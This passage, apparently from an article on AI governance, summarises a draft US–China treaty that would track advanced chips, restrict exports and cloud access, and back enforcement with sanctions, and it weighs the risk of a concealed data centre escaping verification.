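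The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses this problem by starting with both the United States and China. Members would track new chips from the factory to a monitored site and stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty and limit those countries' access to cloud computing. A country that refused to join could keep the chips it had but would struggle to get many more. If it still tried to build superintelligence, the draft would let members respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

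These measures depend heavily on China's membership. A small country outside the treaty would have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips, but China could make its own. Within the treaty, the United States and China would each have to trust that the other was not hiding a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even 10,000, running at 40 per cent of top speed, would reach the treaty's ceiling for new models in three days.
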